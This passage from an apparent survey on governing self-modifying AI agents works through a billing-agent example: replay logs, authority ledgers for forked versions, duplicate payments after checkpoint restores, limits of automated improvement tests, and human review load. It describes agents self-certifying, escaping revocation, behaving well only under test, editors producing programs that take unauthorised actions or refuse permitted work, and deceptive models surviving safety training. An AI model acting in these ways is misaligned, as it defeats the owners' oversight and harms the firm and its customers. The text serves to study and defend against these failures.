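where f is a fixed procedure for applying one event. The events include the agent's goals, rules, tool calls and results, and each one can point to the event that caused it.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so running the agent again would not normally reproduce its history. ActiveGraph avoids this by storing every answer under a hash of the exact request. During a replay, it uses the stored answer instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, it also runs the agent's code again and stops at the first event that differs from the log.

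The agent's rules are part of the logged state, so the log records a self-modification as an ordinary event. The billing firm could reconstruct its agent as it was just before it gained the new payment tool, find the event that led to the tool, and see how the agent's behaviour changed afterwards. To restore that version, the firm would calculate its state from the log entries up to that point and keep the later entries as evidence.

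Nakajima says that the paper does not build or evaluate a self-improving agent. Its demonstration is a research task on three companies as possible investments. The task uses 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and produces 671 events. Two runs gave identical logs because both used answers recorded in advance. This shows that replay works on a small example, but gives no evidence about an agent that rewrites itself.

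ActiveGraph replays a run from the beginning, which would be slow for an agent with millions of events. Nakajima also leaves open how to order events when several programs write to one log, as they would if the firm tested candidates while the live version worked. Replay cannot reverse anything outside the system. If the agent sends a refund, the money moves the first time, and a replay only reads the provider's recorded response.

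A successful replay also doesn't show that the log is genuine. Someone who controlled the store could change a recorded answer from the provider, run the agent's code to generate matching later events, and save a log that replays without an error. As with a hash chain, the owner has to keep a recent hash outside the store to detect the change, and needs the provider's own records to find out what it paid.

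## Replacing, forking and rolling back versions without multiplying authority

The audit trail can show which version of the billing agent made a payment. Whether that version should have been able to pay depends on how the firm deployed it and what happened to the permissions of the version it replaced.

### Installing what the reviewers approved

Suppose reviewers approve a candidate version at noon and a release program installs the contents of its folder an hour later. If the agent edits a file in the meantime, even to correct a mistake, the program installs code that nobody approved.

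Ouroboros, by Razzhigaev and colleagues, guards against this by hashing the proposed edits before and after its models review them, and it abandons the commit if the hashes differ. Any later write also cancels the review evidence, and a panel with too few reviewers cannot record a clean pass. If the reviewers had approved a payment tool that makes one attempt, changing it to make five would change the hash and stop the installation.

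A matching hash shows only that the edits are the ones the reviewers saw. The same edits can behave differently with another model, a newer library or a changed settings file, so the approval has to cover these too. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, use a manifest with eight entries, including hashes of the code, the choice of model, the skills and their dependencies, the memory policy and the enforcement settings. Their system rejects a manifest with a missing or unknown entry. The owner still has to add an entry for anything else that matters, because changing something outside the manifest doesn't change the manifest's hash.

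### Two children and one budget

Binding approval to content determines which code runs, but not how much money it may spend. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and run one payment process at a time. It produces two new versions with harmless changes. Both pass a rule that checks each version separately against the parent's limit, and both receive the parent's permissions. Together they can spend 200 units and run two payment processes at a time. The single-agent ceiling described earlier would not prevent this, because each version is below it.

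The billing firm might have good reason to run two versions, perhaps one for online orders and one for shop orders. Copying the code does no harm, but if each version also gets a copy of the full budget, together they can spend twice what the owner approved.

Zhu and Wang therefore separate a version's content from its authority. They call each installed version a generation and give it an identifier of its own. In simplified form,

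id = H(grant, parent, ancestors, n, m),

where *m* is the hash of the manifest and *n* is a serial number that the system never reuses. Two installations of identical code have the same *m* but different values of *n*, so they have different identifiers and separate permissions.

Three components outside the agent's control maintain this arrangement. The registry records each generation's manifest and parent. The ledger records which generations are active, what each may do, and how much each has spent. The broker checks every payment against the ledger and records the spending in the same step. A candidate under test cannot make real payments, because the ledger does not list it as active.

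The ledger enforces two limits. Let *G* be the lifetime grant, *S* the total that all generations under that grant have spent, bᵢ the amount that active generation *i* has left, and *C* the ceiling on current exposure. Then

S + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ G,

b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ C.

Money already spent counts against the lifetime grant, so replacing a version that has used up its budget does not refill that budget. When the owner issues a new grant, the exposure ceiling *C* limits how much the agents have available at once. If *C* is 100 and the agents have spent their first grant of 100, the owner can issue another 100, and total spending may then reach 200. The ceiling does not limit how many grants the owner issues, so a careless owner could still authorise far too much.

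The table follows the billing agent through a fork, in which two children replace one parent, and a rollback.

| Event | Spent so far | Left to active versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original version starts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| It pays 30 units in refunds | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| The firm replaces it with an online version and a shop version | 30 | 40 + 30 | 100 |
| The online version pays 10 units | 40 | 30 + 30 | 100 |
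| The firm rolls the online version back to the original code | 40 | 30 + 30 | 100 |

The restored version runs the same code as the original, which once had 100 units, but it can receive at most the 30 units left to the version it replaces. It also gets a new identifier, so the original version's approvals do not apply to it.

The ledger would also reduce the damage from the faulty payment tool. If the online version had the fault and a budget of 40 units, two refunds of 15 would go through and the third would fail, because it would bring the total to 45. The customer would receive 30 units instead of 75.

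This accounting makes the agents less flexible. In the prototype, two active generations cannot hold the same permission, so the firm would have to define online refunds and shop refunds as separate permissions. Zhu and Wang also provide no operation for merging two generations or moving unspent money between them. If the online version ran out while the shop version still had 30 units, the firm would have to retire both before it could issue a new grant.

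### Six failures that separate checks miss

Zhu and Wang describe six cases in which every step looks acceptable on its own, but the versions together gain authority they should not have. The examples here apply these cases to the billing firm.

| Failure | Example | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling duplication | Two children each receive all 70 units that their parent had left | One running total for all active versions |
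| Combined permissions | One child may read customer records and another may email outsiders; the first passes records to the second | A check that one version has permission for the whole action |
| Leak after revocation | The owner revokes a version while its grandchild is offline; the grandchild returns and uses its old permission | A list of every version's ancestors, which the broker checks at each payment |
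| Two live versions | The firm enables a new version, and a crash prevents it from disabling the old one | A single step that makes both changes |
| Replay after rollback | The firm restores old code, which presents its old permission to spend 100 units | A new identity for each installation and a permanent record of spending |
| Self-certification | A candidate approves itself through two accounts that it controls | A record of who controls each approver |

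Combined permissions are probably the hardest of these to control. To block an outgoing email that contains customer records, the broker needs a record of where the data came from as it passed between agents. If the broker receives only the request "send an email", it will allow the message. The prototype uses simple permission labels and has no general rule about dangerous combinations.

The prototype also only partly solves the problem of self-certification. It uses a fixed list to check that the proposer and the approver have different controllers. It does not examine the evidence behind the approval, so an independent but careless approver could still let the faulty payment tool through.

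### Switching versions in one step

A promotion has to disable the old version and enable the new one. If a script enables the new version first, a crash before the second step could leave both versions able to spend the same money. If it disables the old version first, a crash could leave neither able to pay refunds.

Zhu and Wang put both changes in one ledger transaction. After a crash, the ledger shows either the complete old state or the complete new one. The ledger also puts payments and promotions in a single order. A payment before the promotion uses the old version's budget, and any new payment afterwards must come from the new version. A fork works the same way, except the transaction enables all the children at once.

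The owner does not have to find and stop every old process, because the broker refuses new requests from old processes. But these processes may still hold customer data in memory, so the firm should stop them when it can. A payment the broker accepted before the switch may reach the customer afterwards, and it still counts against the old version.

The budget has to stay fixed while the firm prepares a replacement. If the ledger sets aside 30 units for the new version and the old one then spends 10, some of the reserved money is gone. To prevent this, the prototype blocks new payments from the old version after reserving the money. It has no timer to release an abandoned reservation, so a stalled promotion could stop refunds until someone intervened.

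### Revoking an ancestor

Replacing a version normally doesn't affect its successors' authority, but revoking it does. Suppose version 1 of the billing agent leads to version 2, which leads to version 3. The owner then discovers that an attacker planted an instruction in version 2's memory. Version 3 may have inherited the instruction.

Each generation carries a permanent mark of its own as well as the marks of all its ancestors. If *a(g)* is the mark of generation *g*, its full set is

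A(g) = A(parent of g) ∪ {a(g)}.

To revoke version 2, the owner adds its mark to a permanent list. The broker refuses any generation whose set contains a mark on that list, so version 3 can't make new payments. A descendant that has been offline for a week is also refused when it next tries to pay. Any new child is refused too, because it inherits the revoked mark.

Revocation also stops a later version in which someone has already removed the planted instruction. Rolling that version back to version 1's code would not restore its authority, because the rollback creates a new descendant of version 2. The owner has to issue an independent new grant, and can do so only when no version in the group is active, so branches that never contained the instruction have to stop too. Zhu and Wang require this so that an agent cannot escape a revocation by relabelling its old permissions as new ones.

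Their protocol also requires fresh approval for an ordinary rollback. Ouroboros instead allows recovery to a previously reviewed state without another review. This is faster when a new version is causing damage, but the earlier approval may be out of date. Reviewers might have found a security flaw in the old code since then, or the payment provider might have changed its service. The billing firm could disable the faulty version at once and require a brief check before restarting the old one. Refunds would pause during the check, which is usually better than paying them wrongly.

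### How well the succession protocol has held up

Zhu and Wang tested their prototype on 32 cases with fixed expected answers, 14 to allow and 18 to deny. In 24 of the cases, one of six parts of an agent changed, such as its code or choice of model. Each change left the agent's permissions alone, reduced them, expanded them or weakened a control. The other eight cases involved replacements, forks, revocations and similar events.

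The prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 cases. It did so again in all 64 replays when the researchers ran each case through two different command interfaces. A separately written checker accepted all 64 records. It also rejected 28 records that the researchers had falsified, even though they had recalculated the surrounding hashes to make each record look intact.

They then compared the protocol with four simpler rules, which they wrote themselves.

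| Rule | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any action while the agent's session and grant remain valid | 14 of 32 | Allowed all 18 forbidden cases |
| Reject any version whose content has changed | 18 of 32 | Blocked all 14 acceptable cases |
| Compare each version separately with a fixed ceiling | 29 of 32 | Missed sibling copying and two violations involving inherited authority |
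| Revoke permissions along recorded delegations | 23 of 32 | Missed nine cases, including overlapping versions and rollbacks |
| The full protocol | 32 of 32 | None |

The fixed ceiling looks nearly as good as the full protocol partly because three-quarters of the cases concern a change to a single version. All three of its errors occur in the six attacks that involve several versions or a version's history. An owner who runs one version at a time and never rolls it back would gain less from the full protocol than one who often forks the agent.

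The perfect score is good evidence that the prototype implements the protocol. But the 32 cases were written to represent the designers' own rules, so the score doesn't measure how often the protocol would prevent harm in real use. The cases also don't include the combined-permissions failure.

The crash tests check the single-step switch more directly. The researchers killed the program at 16 points while it was saving a promotion. It recovered the complete old state 12 times and the complete new state four times, and never left both versions or neither version active. They also ran commands from two competing successors in 32 different orders. Each time, one successor won and the ledger then rejected the old version. These commands ran one at a time on files, so the tests do not cover a ledger spread over several computers or the full range of timing problems in a busy system.

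Two further tests used public self-modifying agents. With OurArk, the researchers created a real descendant, restarted it in a new process and passed authority to it through the broker. The broker then accepted an action from the descendant and refused the same action from its predecessor. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, they used the agent's editing tool to make one prepared change and got the same result, but they did not run its full evolution loop. They also replayed the 32 cases with each agent, though these 64 replays were not separate episodes of self-modification. In both tests the broker ran beside the agent's software rather than inside it.

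Zhu and Wang prove that authority cannot grow under their protocol if ten assumptions hold. One is that every protected action passes through the broker, which the single-agent ceiling also depends on. Another is that the ledger can identify who sent each command. The prototype does not verify the sender, so a program that could send commands in an approver's name might approve its own candidate. A firm would have to add digital signatures or a similar check before relying on the proof. It would also have to keep the ledger, like the audit trail, outside the copies it uses for rollback.

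### Restoring a task halfway through

A rollback installs an older version of the agent. A restore returns a running task to a checkpoint, a state saved earlier in that task. A restore can repeat a payment even when the code has not changed and nobody has copied any permissions.

Restoring an agent can cause problems because a checkpoint doesn't save everything. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents. Some save only the conversation and the agent's place in the task, others mainly save project files, and a third group saves the whole sandbox, including running programs. None of them restores the outside world. The paper identifies five ways even a faithful restore can go wrong, and the table applies them to the billing agent.

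| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state | The restore brings back old code, but the agent's notes still contain a passed test of the newer code |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The saved notes mark a refund as checked, but the saved customer file predates the check |
| The outside world has changed | The restored list of payees includes a supplier the firm has since dropped |
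| A random step turns out differently | A candidate fails one random sample of tests, then passes another after the restore |
| The agent loses the record of an outside action | The agent pays a refund again, or requests a new access key and forgets that an earlier one still works |

The random sample matters for promotion as well as recovery. If a sample catches a particular fault 80% of the time, a candidate with that fault has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The evaluator should therefore choose the sample and store the verdict outside the checkpoint. It should also record the hash of the files examined in each passed test, so that the pass no longer counts if a rollback restores different files.

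Payment providers can usually recognise a repeated request if it carries the same reference number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this protection can fail with language models. In its example, an agent sends Bob $500, and a service Bob controls then crashes the agent. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment and generates a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new request and pays Bob another $500.

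In a test of this using Claude Code with a Qwen model and a simulated bank, all ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. This is strong evidence that the restore caused the duplicates in that set-up, but a test with one model and one simulated bank cannot show how often this happens elsewhere. Restoring an agent also brought back used approvals. A server that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

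Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. If the amount and recipient matched and only the reference number differed, the system would return the old response without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They had not yet built or tested this remedy, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived. It might, for example, mistake a customer's second genuine refund of 15 units for a repeat of the first. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) includes a working repair based on the same choice between replaying an action and starting a new branch. It also gives a machine-checkable definition of how a restored task should behave and measures five agent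 frameworks against it.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, avoids relying on a model's judgement. In its example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. A record that the agent cannot change shows that the approval steps before and after the restore are the same action, so the system reuses the first approval. The record also shows the first payment, so the agent cannot pay the second supplier as well.

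The checker lists every way the task could finish without breaking the rules. It then removes any that could leave a required result impossible to achieve. If any remain, they become the rules for the restored task. Otherwise, the checker blocks the restore and gives a proof that no safe way exists.

Checking a whole task can reveal conflicts that separate checks miss. Suppose a firm's normal plan is to approve a software release and then deploy it, while its emergency plan is to deploy first and report afterwards. Each plan is allowed on its own, but the checker rejects a task that must keep both possible, because deploying first would rule out the normal plan and blocking early deployment would rule out the emergency plan.

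The checker's answer applies only to the record it examined. If the agent makes another call before the new rules take effect, the system discards the answer and checks again, much as Ouroboros discards a review after the code changes. The system also switches to the new rules in a single step, so no call falls partly under the old ones.

These guarantees require someone to register in advance the task's possible calls, the required results, and which calls refer to the same action. The number of possible orders can also grow quickly. Ten calls that can happen in any order have more than 3.6 million (10!) possible orders. Zheng and colleagues used Lean to check proofs of the finite checker and its main runtime rules, and ran 19 tests. The approach suits a payment procedure with a few known steps better than an open-ended task in which the agent keeps inventing tools.

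The billing firm would still need the ledger to divide its budget, because these methods only recognise repeated actions. Suppose the online version, which has 40 units, pays a refund of 15, crashes and requests the same refund under a new reference number. The ledger would allow the second payment because 25 units remain. The broker could prevent the duplicate by attaching the reference itself, as recommended earlier, and deriving it from the order number and the approved refund.

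## Harmful changes that pass a correctly isolated test

The billing firm can follow all the advice so far and still promote a version that causes harm. Suppose the candidate ran in an isolated copy, with no real key and no way to tamper with its evaluator, and the firm tried too few candidates for a lucky pass to be likely. Suppose also that the broker, the root policy and the audit trail all work as designed. A pass is still evidence only about the cases the firm tried, under the rules in force that day.

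An owner can lower the chance that a harmful version goes live, for example by testing more cases, or limit the damage it can do, for example with a spending cap. If a version has a 2% chance of a fault that would cost 1,000 units, the expected loss is 20 units. Halving either the chance or the cost halves the expected loss, but only the cap still helps if the owner has badly misjudged the chance.

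### A candidate that defeats its own test

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can, for all programs, accept every improvement and reject everything else. They treat the current agent as a program *p* and the candidate as a program *q*. Each program has a true score *J*, and *q* is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The test, V(p, q), is a program that always finishes and returns either "accept" or "reject". It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

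The proof uses a very simple score. *J* is 1 if a program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise, *J* is 0. The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that a sound and complete test *V* exists.
2. Take a current version *p* that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
3. Build a candidate *q* that first computes V(p, q), the verdict on itself. If the verdict is "accept", *q* outputs 0. If it is "reject", *q* outputs 1.
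4. If *V* accepts *q*, then J(q) = 0. *V* has accepted a candidate that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
5. If *V* rejects *q*, then J(q) = 1. *V* has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.
6. Either verdict is wrong, so *V* cannot exist.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that *q* can refer to its own finished code, as step 3 requires, without circularity. For any mechanical procedure *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like f(e). Here, *f* takes a program *e* and produces one that computes V(p, e), then outputs 0 after "accept" and 1 after "reject". Applied to this *f*, the theorem gives a *q* that responds in this way to the verdict on itself.

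The argument also works for more realistic scores, as long as a program's score depends only on what it does and some behaviours score higher than others. It assumes that the test always finishes and that a candidate can be any program, including one that runs the test. The last assumption is the least realistic for the billing firm, whose candidates cannot read the evaluator's code.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can reliably answer any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all other programs. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the test. They also prove that the same obstacle remains when a program only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

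These worst-case results show that an owner who wants a guarantee has to give something up. They leave open how often ordinary candidates wrongly pass ordinary tests, and they do not rule out useful tests.

### What it costs to escape the argument

Making the test random does not avoid the theorem's limit. Suppose a test tosses coins, finishes whatever the tosses, and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact chance that the test accepts, and accept if that chance is at least a half. This program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Choosing refund cases at random can still make it harder for an agent to prepare for particular ones.

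Concealment is more useful in practice, because an agent that doesn't know *V* cannot build *q* from it. But *q* still exists, so concealment doesn't provide a guarantee for all candidates. An agent may also learn to predict the test from past verdicts or leaked transcripts. Withholding all such information would prevent this, but the agent would then get no feedback on its rejected work.

A guarantee becomes possible if the owner limits the test itself. Moser and colleagues consider a fixed number of candidates, limit the time for generating each one, and give each a fixed number of steps. A program can then run them all and return one that does better within the limit. The self-referring candidate no longer causes a contradiction, because it would run out of time trying to run the whole test inside itself.

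However, this guarantee covers only what happens within the time limit. Suppose the billing agent handles ten refund cases correctly but too slowly for the test to count any of them, and each new version speeds up one case but gets another wrong.

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 6 | 2 |
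| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| After 4 changes | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The test accepts all five changes because each one increases the number of timely successes, but the number of refunds the agent eventually gets right falls from ten to five. This can happen without anyone attacking the test. A longer test would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally alongside the quick tests. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the agent adapted to the schedule.

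An owner can also tolerate wrong rejections. The Gödel machine accepts a candidate only with a proof that it is an improvement, so it never accepts a bad one if the proof system is sound. However, it misses infinitely many real improvements, because no proof system of this kind can prove them all.

Tolerating rejections also has a drawback when the test is a classifier, a program that sorts changes into safe and unsafe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines this for systems that change their own model parameters. If the classifier's chance of accepting an unsafe change stays at 1%, then 1,000 unsafe proposals lead to ten expected acceptances, and the total keeps growing. If the chance in round *n* is 0.01/n² instead, the expected total never exceeds about 0.016. But safe and unsafe changes partly resemble each other, so a classifier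 this strict also rejects more and more of the safe ones, until improvement stops.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports that all 18 classifiers in its experiments failed, including a neural network that had classified every training example correctly. It proposes instead verifying mathematically that all parameter settings within a certain distance of the current one are safe. This allows continued improvement, but the guarantee covers only the range of situations specified in advance. For large language models, the guarantee also depends on an estimate of how sharply behaviour can change, and the experiment tested safety with only ten prompts. The method would be hard to apply to a new payment tool, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two pieces of code.

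Narrower limits on what the agent may change seem more practical for the billing firm. The firm could forbid new payment code and let the agent choose only the number of retries, from 0 to 5, and one of four waiting times. That leaves 24 candidates, and the firm could test each one on all its refund cases. This lowers the chance of a harmful change, but the agent can no longer repair a fault in the payment code.

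Milder limits need not reduce performance much. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, a harness that was revised one part at a time, with a check on each revision, solved 16 of the 40 bug-fixing tasks. A harness that an optimiser rewrote all at once, without checks, solved 17 but processed almost ten times as much text. With a stronger model, the first harness solved 15 tasks and the second solved 12. The part-by-part revision needed 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the full rewrite. None of the tasks measured safety, so the experiment shows how such limits affect performance and search effort, but not how much harm they prevent.

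The theorem covers only fully automatic tests, not human judgement. People might therefore catch harmful changes that a program cannot, but the theorem is no evidence that they will.

### When conditions change after the test

A sound test result can go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Darwin Gödel Machine team) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that decide whether to carry out protected actions. The original programs were correct but inefficient. Language models repeatedly edited them to improve their efficiency, with instructions to keep every authorisation rule.

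One edit saves money by reusing the result of an earlier permission check. The edited program stores the result with an access token's version number and checks again only when that number changes. This is safe if every change in permission also changes the number. After four generations of full testing, the researchers made permission in one task also depend on a second grant, which someone could withdraw without changing the token's version number. If that happened, the program would keep acting on the old result.

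The experiment divided 72 histories equally between three editing models. After the rule changed, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did all the original programs.

When the system kept editing the current program and checked the results against the new rule, it removed every unsafe program within one generation. The failures lasted when it chose from an archive using old scores. Zhang and colleagues compared re-testing the program the system would edit next with re-testing the program it would run.

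| What the system re-tested | Unsafe programs running at the end, out of 72 | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to edit next | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to run | 0 | 2 |
| Both programs | 0 | 0 |

For an owner with limited time, re-testing the program that will run is the priority. Re-testing increased the average number of test runs per history by 23%, from 439 to about 540, and the selected programs still cost 36% less to run than the originals.

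The researchers repeated the experiment using parts of two existing search systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories, old scores kept the same unsafe programs in use even after 100 edits, although each archive already contained a correct program. In one case, the unsafe program had a recorded score of 0.108 and would have scored zero under the new rule, but the system kept selecting it over a correct program from the ninth edit.

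All 22 failures involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but the problem also appeared with Sonnet in another task, built on the permission-checking library Casbin. In that task, old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe.

Re-testing cannot replace writing better tests. Updating all the stored scores removed every unsafe program on the original tests, but 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events that the editors had not seen, compared with 25 under the old scores. One of the three stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated that number, which made an old answer for request B look current.

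Restoring the last version that passed the old tests is also risky. When the rule changed in the 72-history experiment, 20 such versions were unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways, so a fallback has to pass the current tests too. In a further 24 histories, a new rule made every stored program invalid, including the original, and the system had to pause to avoid unauthorised actions. It found a working repair after one generation in 23 of these histories and after two in the other.

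The tasks were constructed, with correct tests and correct starting programs, so 22 out of 48 does not estimate how often deployed agents fail. The experiments were also easier than practice in one respect, because the new rules arrived with tests for them. In practice, a payment provider might change how it confirms refunds without telling the billing firm. Re-testing lowers the chance of harm only after someone notices the change. Until then, a spending cap at the broker limits the loss.

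### Flaws that later versions inherit

If an agent accepts a flawed change, its next version starts from the flawed code. Other tools may come to depend on that code, which makes the flaw harder to remove.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of revising a program in tasks where it had to respect a simulated user's consent. In 72 histories, the editor always started from the current program, and in 72 matching histories, it always started from the original correct one. Testing was limited for the first three generations and complete after that. The program became unsafe at some point in 61 of the histories that built on current code and in 63 of those that returned to the original. After 12 generations, it was still unsafe in 48 histories in the first group and 7 in the second. Building on current code therefore had little effect on how many histories became unsafe, but it greatly reduced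 how many recovered.

The researchers also gave editors the same 42 failed programs and full information about the failures. When the editors revised the failed code, 14 programs were still unsafe after six generations, compared with one when they revised the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all 42 with either method, so returning to the original helps most when the editor is weak.

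Detecting a flaw doesn't necessarily stop the flawed program. If the live version and all the candidates fail the test, a system may keep the live version because no passing candidate can replace it. In a separate set of 198 histories, this rule kept an unsafe program running for another generation 346 times, 345 of them with Qwen3 Coder as the editor. The system can instead restore a version that passes the current tests and keep working on the repair. In 14 matched cases where every candidate failed, restoring the correct original always ended the unsafe behaviour, while keeping the live version never did.

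This protection reduced the savings from optimisation but did not eliminate them. Across 288 histories covering four kinds of task, programs that built on current code with limited early testing were 61% cheaper to run than the originals, but only 193 of them were fully correct. With full testing from the start, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43%. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded the savings when each version handled only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost, including tests, was about 37% lower than the original's.

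An agent can also inherit information that was harmless when first stored but became unsafe through later changes. Suppose a clerk tells the billing agent that one customer's refunds need no further checks this week. The agent saves this as a note, later shortens it to "regular customers need no checks", and then builds that rule into a tool. The original instruction was legitimate, but each step applied it more widely. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general pattern and argue that permission to store information should not count as permission to act on it.

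Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a dangerous tool may remain in an agent's library through many versions because it is useful. Shah and Kathrotia note that corrupted training tasks can leave a self-modifying agent with lasting unsafe rules.

To remove an inherited flaw, the owner has to find everything derived from it. Blocking one bad refund stops that payment, but the faulty rule may survive in a note or another tool. In the research they surveyed, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well such repairs work, especially once an agent starts changing itself again. Even a successful repair may not last. In one of the 100-edit histories, the selected program was correct at edit 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, and its code was different each time.

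The billing firm could therefore run its full set of tests on the whole agent after every change, and keep each case that has ever revealed a flaw. That lowers the chance of a flaw surviving or returning. It could also give stored approvals an expiry date, which would limit how long a mistaken approval could do damage. Revoking a flawed version along with its descendants, as Zhu and Wang's protocol does, also limits the damage.

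### Behaviour that differs under test

The self-referring candidate in the impossibility proof has to compute the verdict that the test will give it. A real candidate could use much less information to pass a test and then cause harm, by behaving well whenever it saw signs of a test.

This can happen by accident. Suppose an earlier version of the billing agent turned off retries whenever it detected a test key, so that its tests would run faster. A later candidate inherits this setting and adds the faulty payment tool. It makes one payment in the isolated copy, where the stand-in key turns retries off, but may make five in live use, where a different key leaves them on.

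A test can also miss a fault by ending too early. Zhang and colleagues took customer-service conversations in which a customer had withdrawn consent, and asked models to propose the next action without carrying it out. The models proposed no unauthorised changes in 224 attempts immediately after the withdrawal, but 42 in 224 attempts after four further exchanges about neutral matters, and 21 after 12 exchanges. The numbers were similar after six generations of optimisation, so the experiment gives no evidence that self-improvement made this fault more common.

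Deliberate differences between an agent's behaviour in testing and in use are harder to study. Researchers have found that language models can recognise some tests, and that some models behave better when they do. In AISI's experiment, a sandboxed agent worked out which organisation was testing it. Researchers have also trained models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour could survive later safety training. These findings make the risk credible, but they don't show how often an agent would write a new version of itself that behaved well only under test.

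The firm can lower this risk by removing signs that distinguish a test from real work. With a broker like Airlock's, the live version holds only stand-in keys, just as the test copy does, so seeing one need not reveal a test. The firm can also vary the length of conversations and the timing of replies. Some signs will remain, because an isolated copy has no real customers waiting for money.

A gradual release can catch some of what remains. The new version starts with a small share of real refunds and a small budget, and the firm increases both if nothing goes wrong. Moser and colleagues recommend gradual release as one of several protections but do not measure its effect. A simple calculation shows that it can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one refund in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 refunds is

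1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The firm would need about 3,000 refunds to raise that chance to 95%, but the small budget limits the loss from the first refund, whether or not anyone notices the fault.

A version that behaved well only while its permissions were small would pass every stage of the release. Testing it on more refunds at the same stage would not reveal this, so the firm should set each larger budget at an amount it could afford to lose. The firm should also keep some limits fixed however good the version's record is, such as human approval for payments above 20 units.

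## The work left to human owners and overseers

This design leaves some jobs to people. A clerk approves refunds above 20 units. The owner has to change the root policy when it no longer fits, issue and revoke credentials, approve promotions, read the audit trail and stop the agent when something goes wrong. The design helps only if these people have the time and knowledge to do their jobs properly.

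The billing firm might change its payment limit twice a year and issue a few keys a month. It would rarely need to stop the agent, but somebody would have to be ready to at any hour. The agent generates the promotions and log entries, so the work of handling them grows as the agent gets busier.

### How much there is to review

The Ouroboros agent that talked with the public for 161 days, which Razzhigaev and colleagues call Hope, gives an idea of the volume. By 6 August 2026, it had made 1,522 attempts to edit itself that went to review, and its repository contained 1,085 self-modification commits (saved changes). Hope wrote 94.2% of the commits. If a person had spent 30 minutes on each attempt, the reviews would have taken

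1,522 × 0.5 / 161 ≈ 4.7 hours a day,

including weekends. The half hour is an assumption, and a change to payment code could take much longer. The table shows how the load falls if the person reads fewer changes.

| What the person reads | Changes a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Every commit | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Only attempts that pass a panel of models which blocks 63.5% | 3.5 | 1.7 |

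The last row uses the block rate that Razzhigaev and colleagues report for recent reviews. That rate probably did not hold for the whole period, because only about 556 attempts would then have passed, roughly half the number of commits. Either the panel became stricter over time or the two counts cover different things.

A panel of language models reviewed each proposed edit and could block it. If the owner chose the *max* setting, another model also considered how the edit fitted the agent's goals, its prompts and the rest of its code. The *low* setting skipped this whole-repository review. A person could hardly do this review instead, because Hope's published code ran to 175,755 lines and would take about 350 hours to read once at 500 lines an hour.

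A high block rate suggests that the panel didn't approve edits automatically, but it doesn't show how accurate the panel's decisions were. To measure accuracy, someone would have to check how many blocked edits were harmless and how many accepted edits were harmful.

Reading the log is no easier. Hope handled 222,474 public messages, about 1,400 a day, and reading one day's messages at ten seconds each would take almost four hours. Models therefore have to do much of the log reading too, and select what a person sees.

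### Three ways to divide the approvals

OurArk requires a person to merge every change. That person has to answer for each change before it takes effect, and may notice that a change is unwise even though it passes every test. But waiting for review delays changes. Suppose the billing agent's owner could review six changes a day and the agent proposed them as often as Hope. The queue would pass 100 within a month, and an urgent repair to the refund code might be waiting in it.

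The owner would be tempted to read faster. At three minutes each, a day's changes take less than half an hour to review, but at that speed the owner is approving them out of habit. Such an approval may be worse than none, because other people will assume someone checked the change. Zhao and Zhao did not measure how long OurArk's reviewers keep reading carefully.

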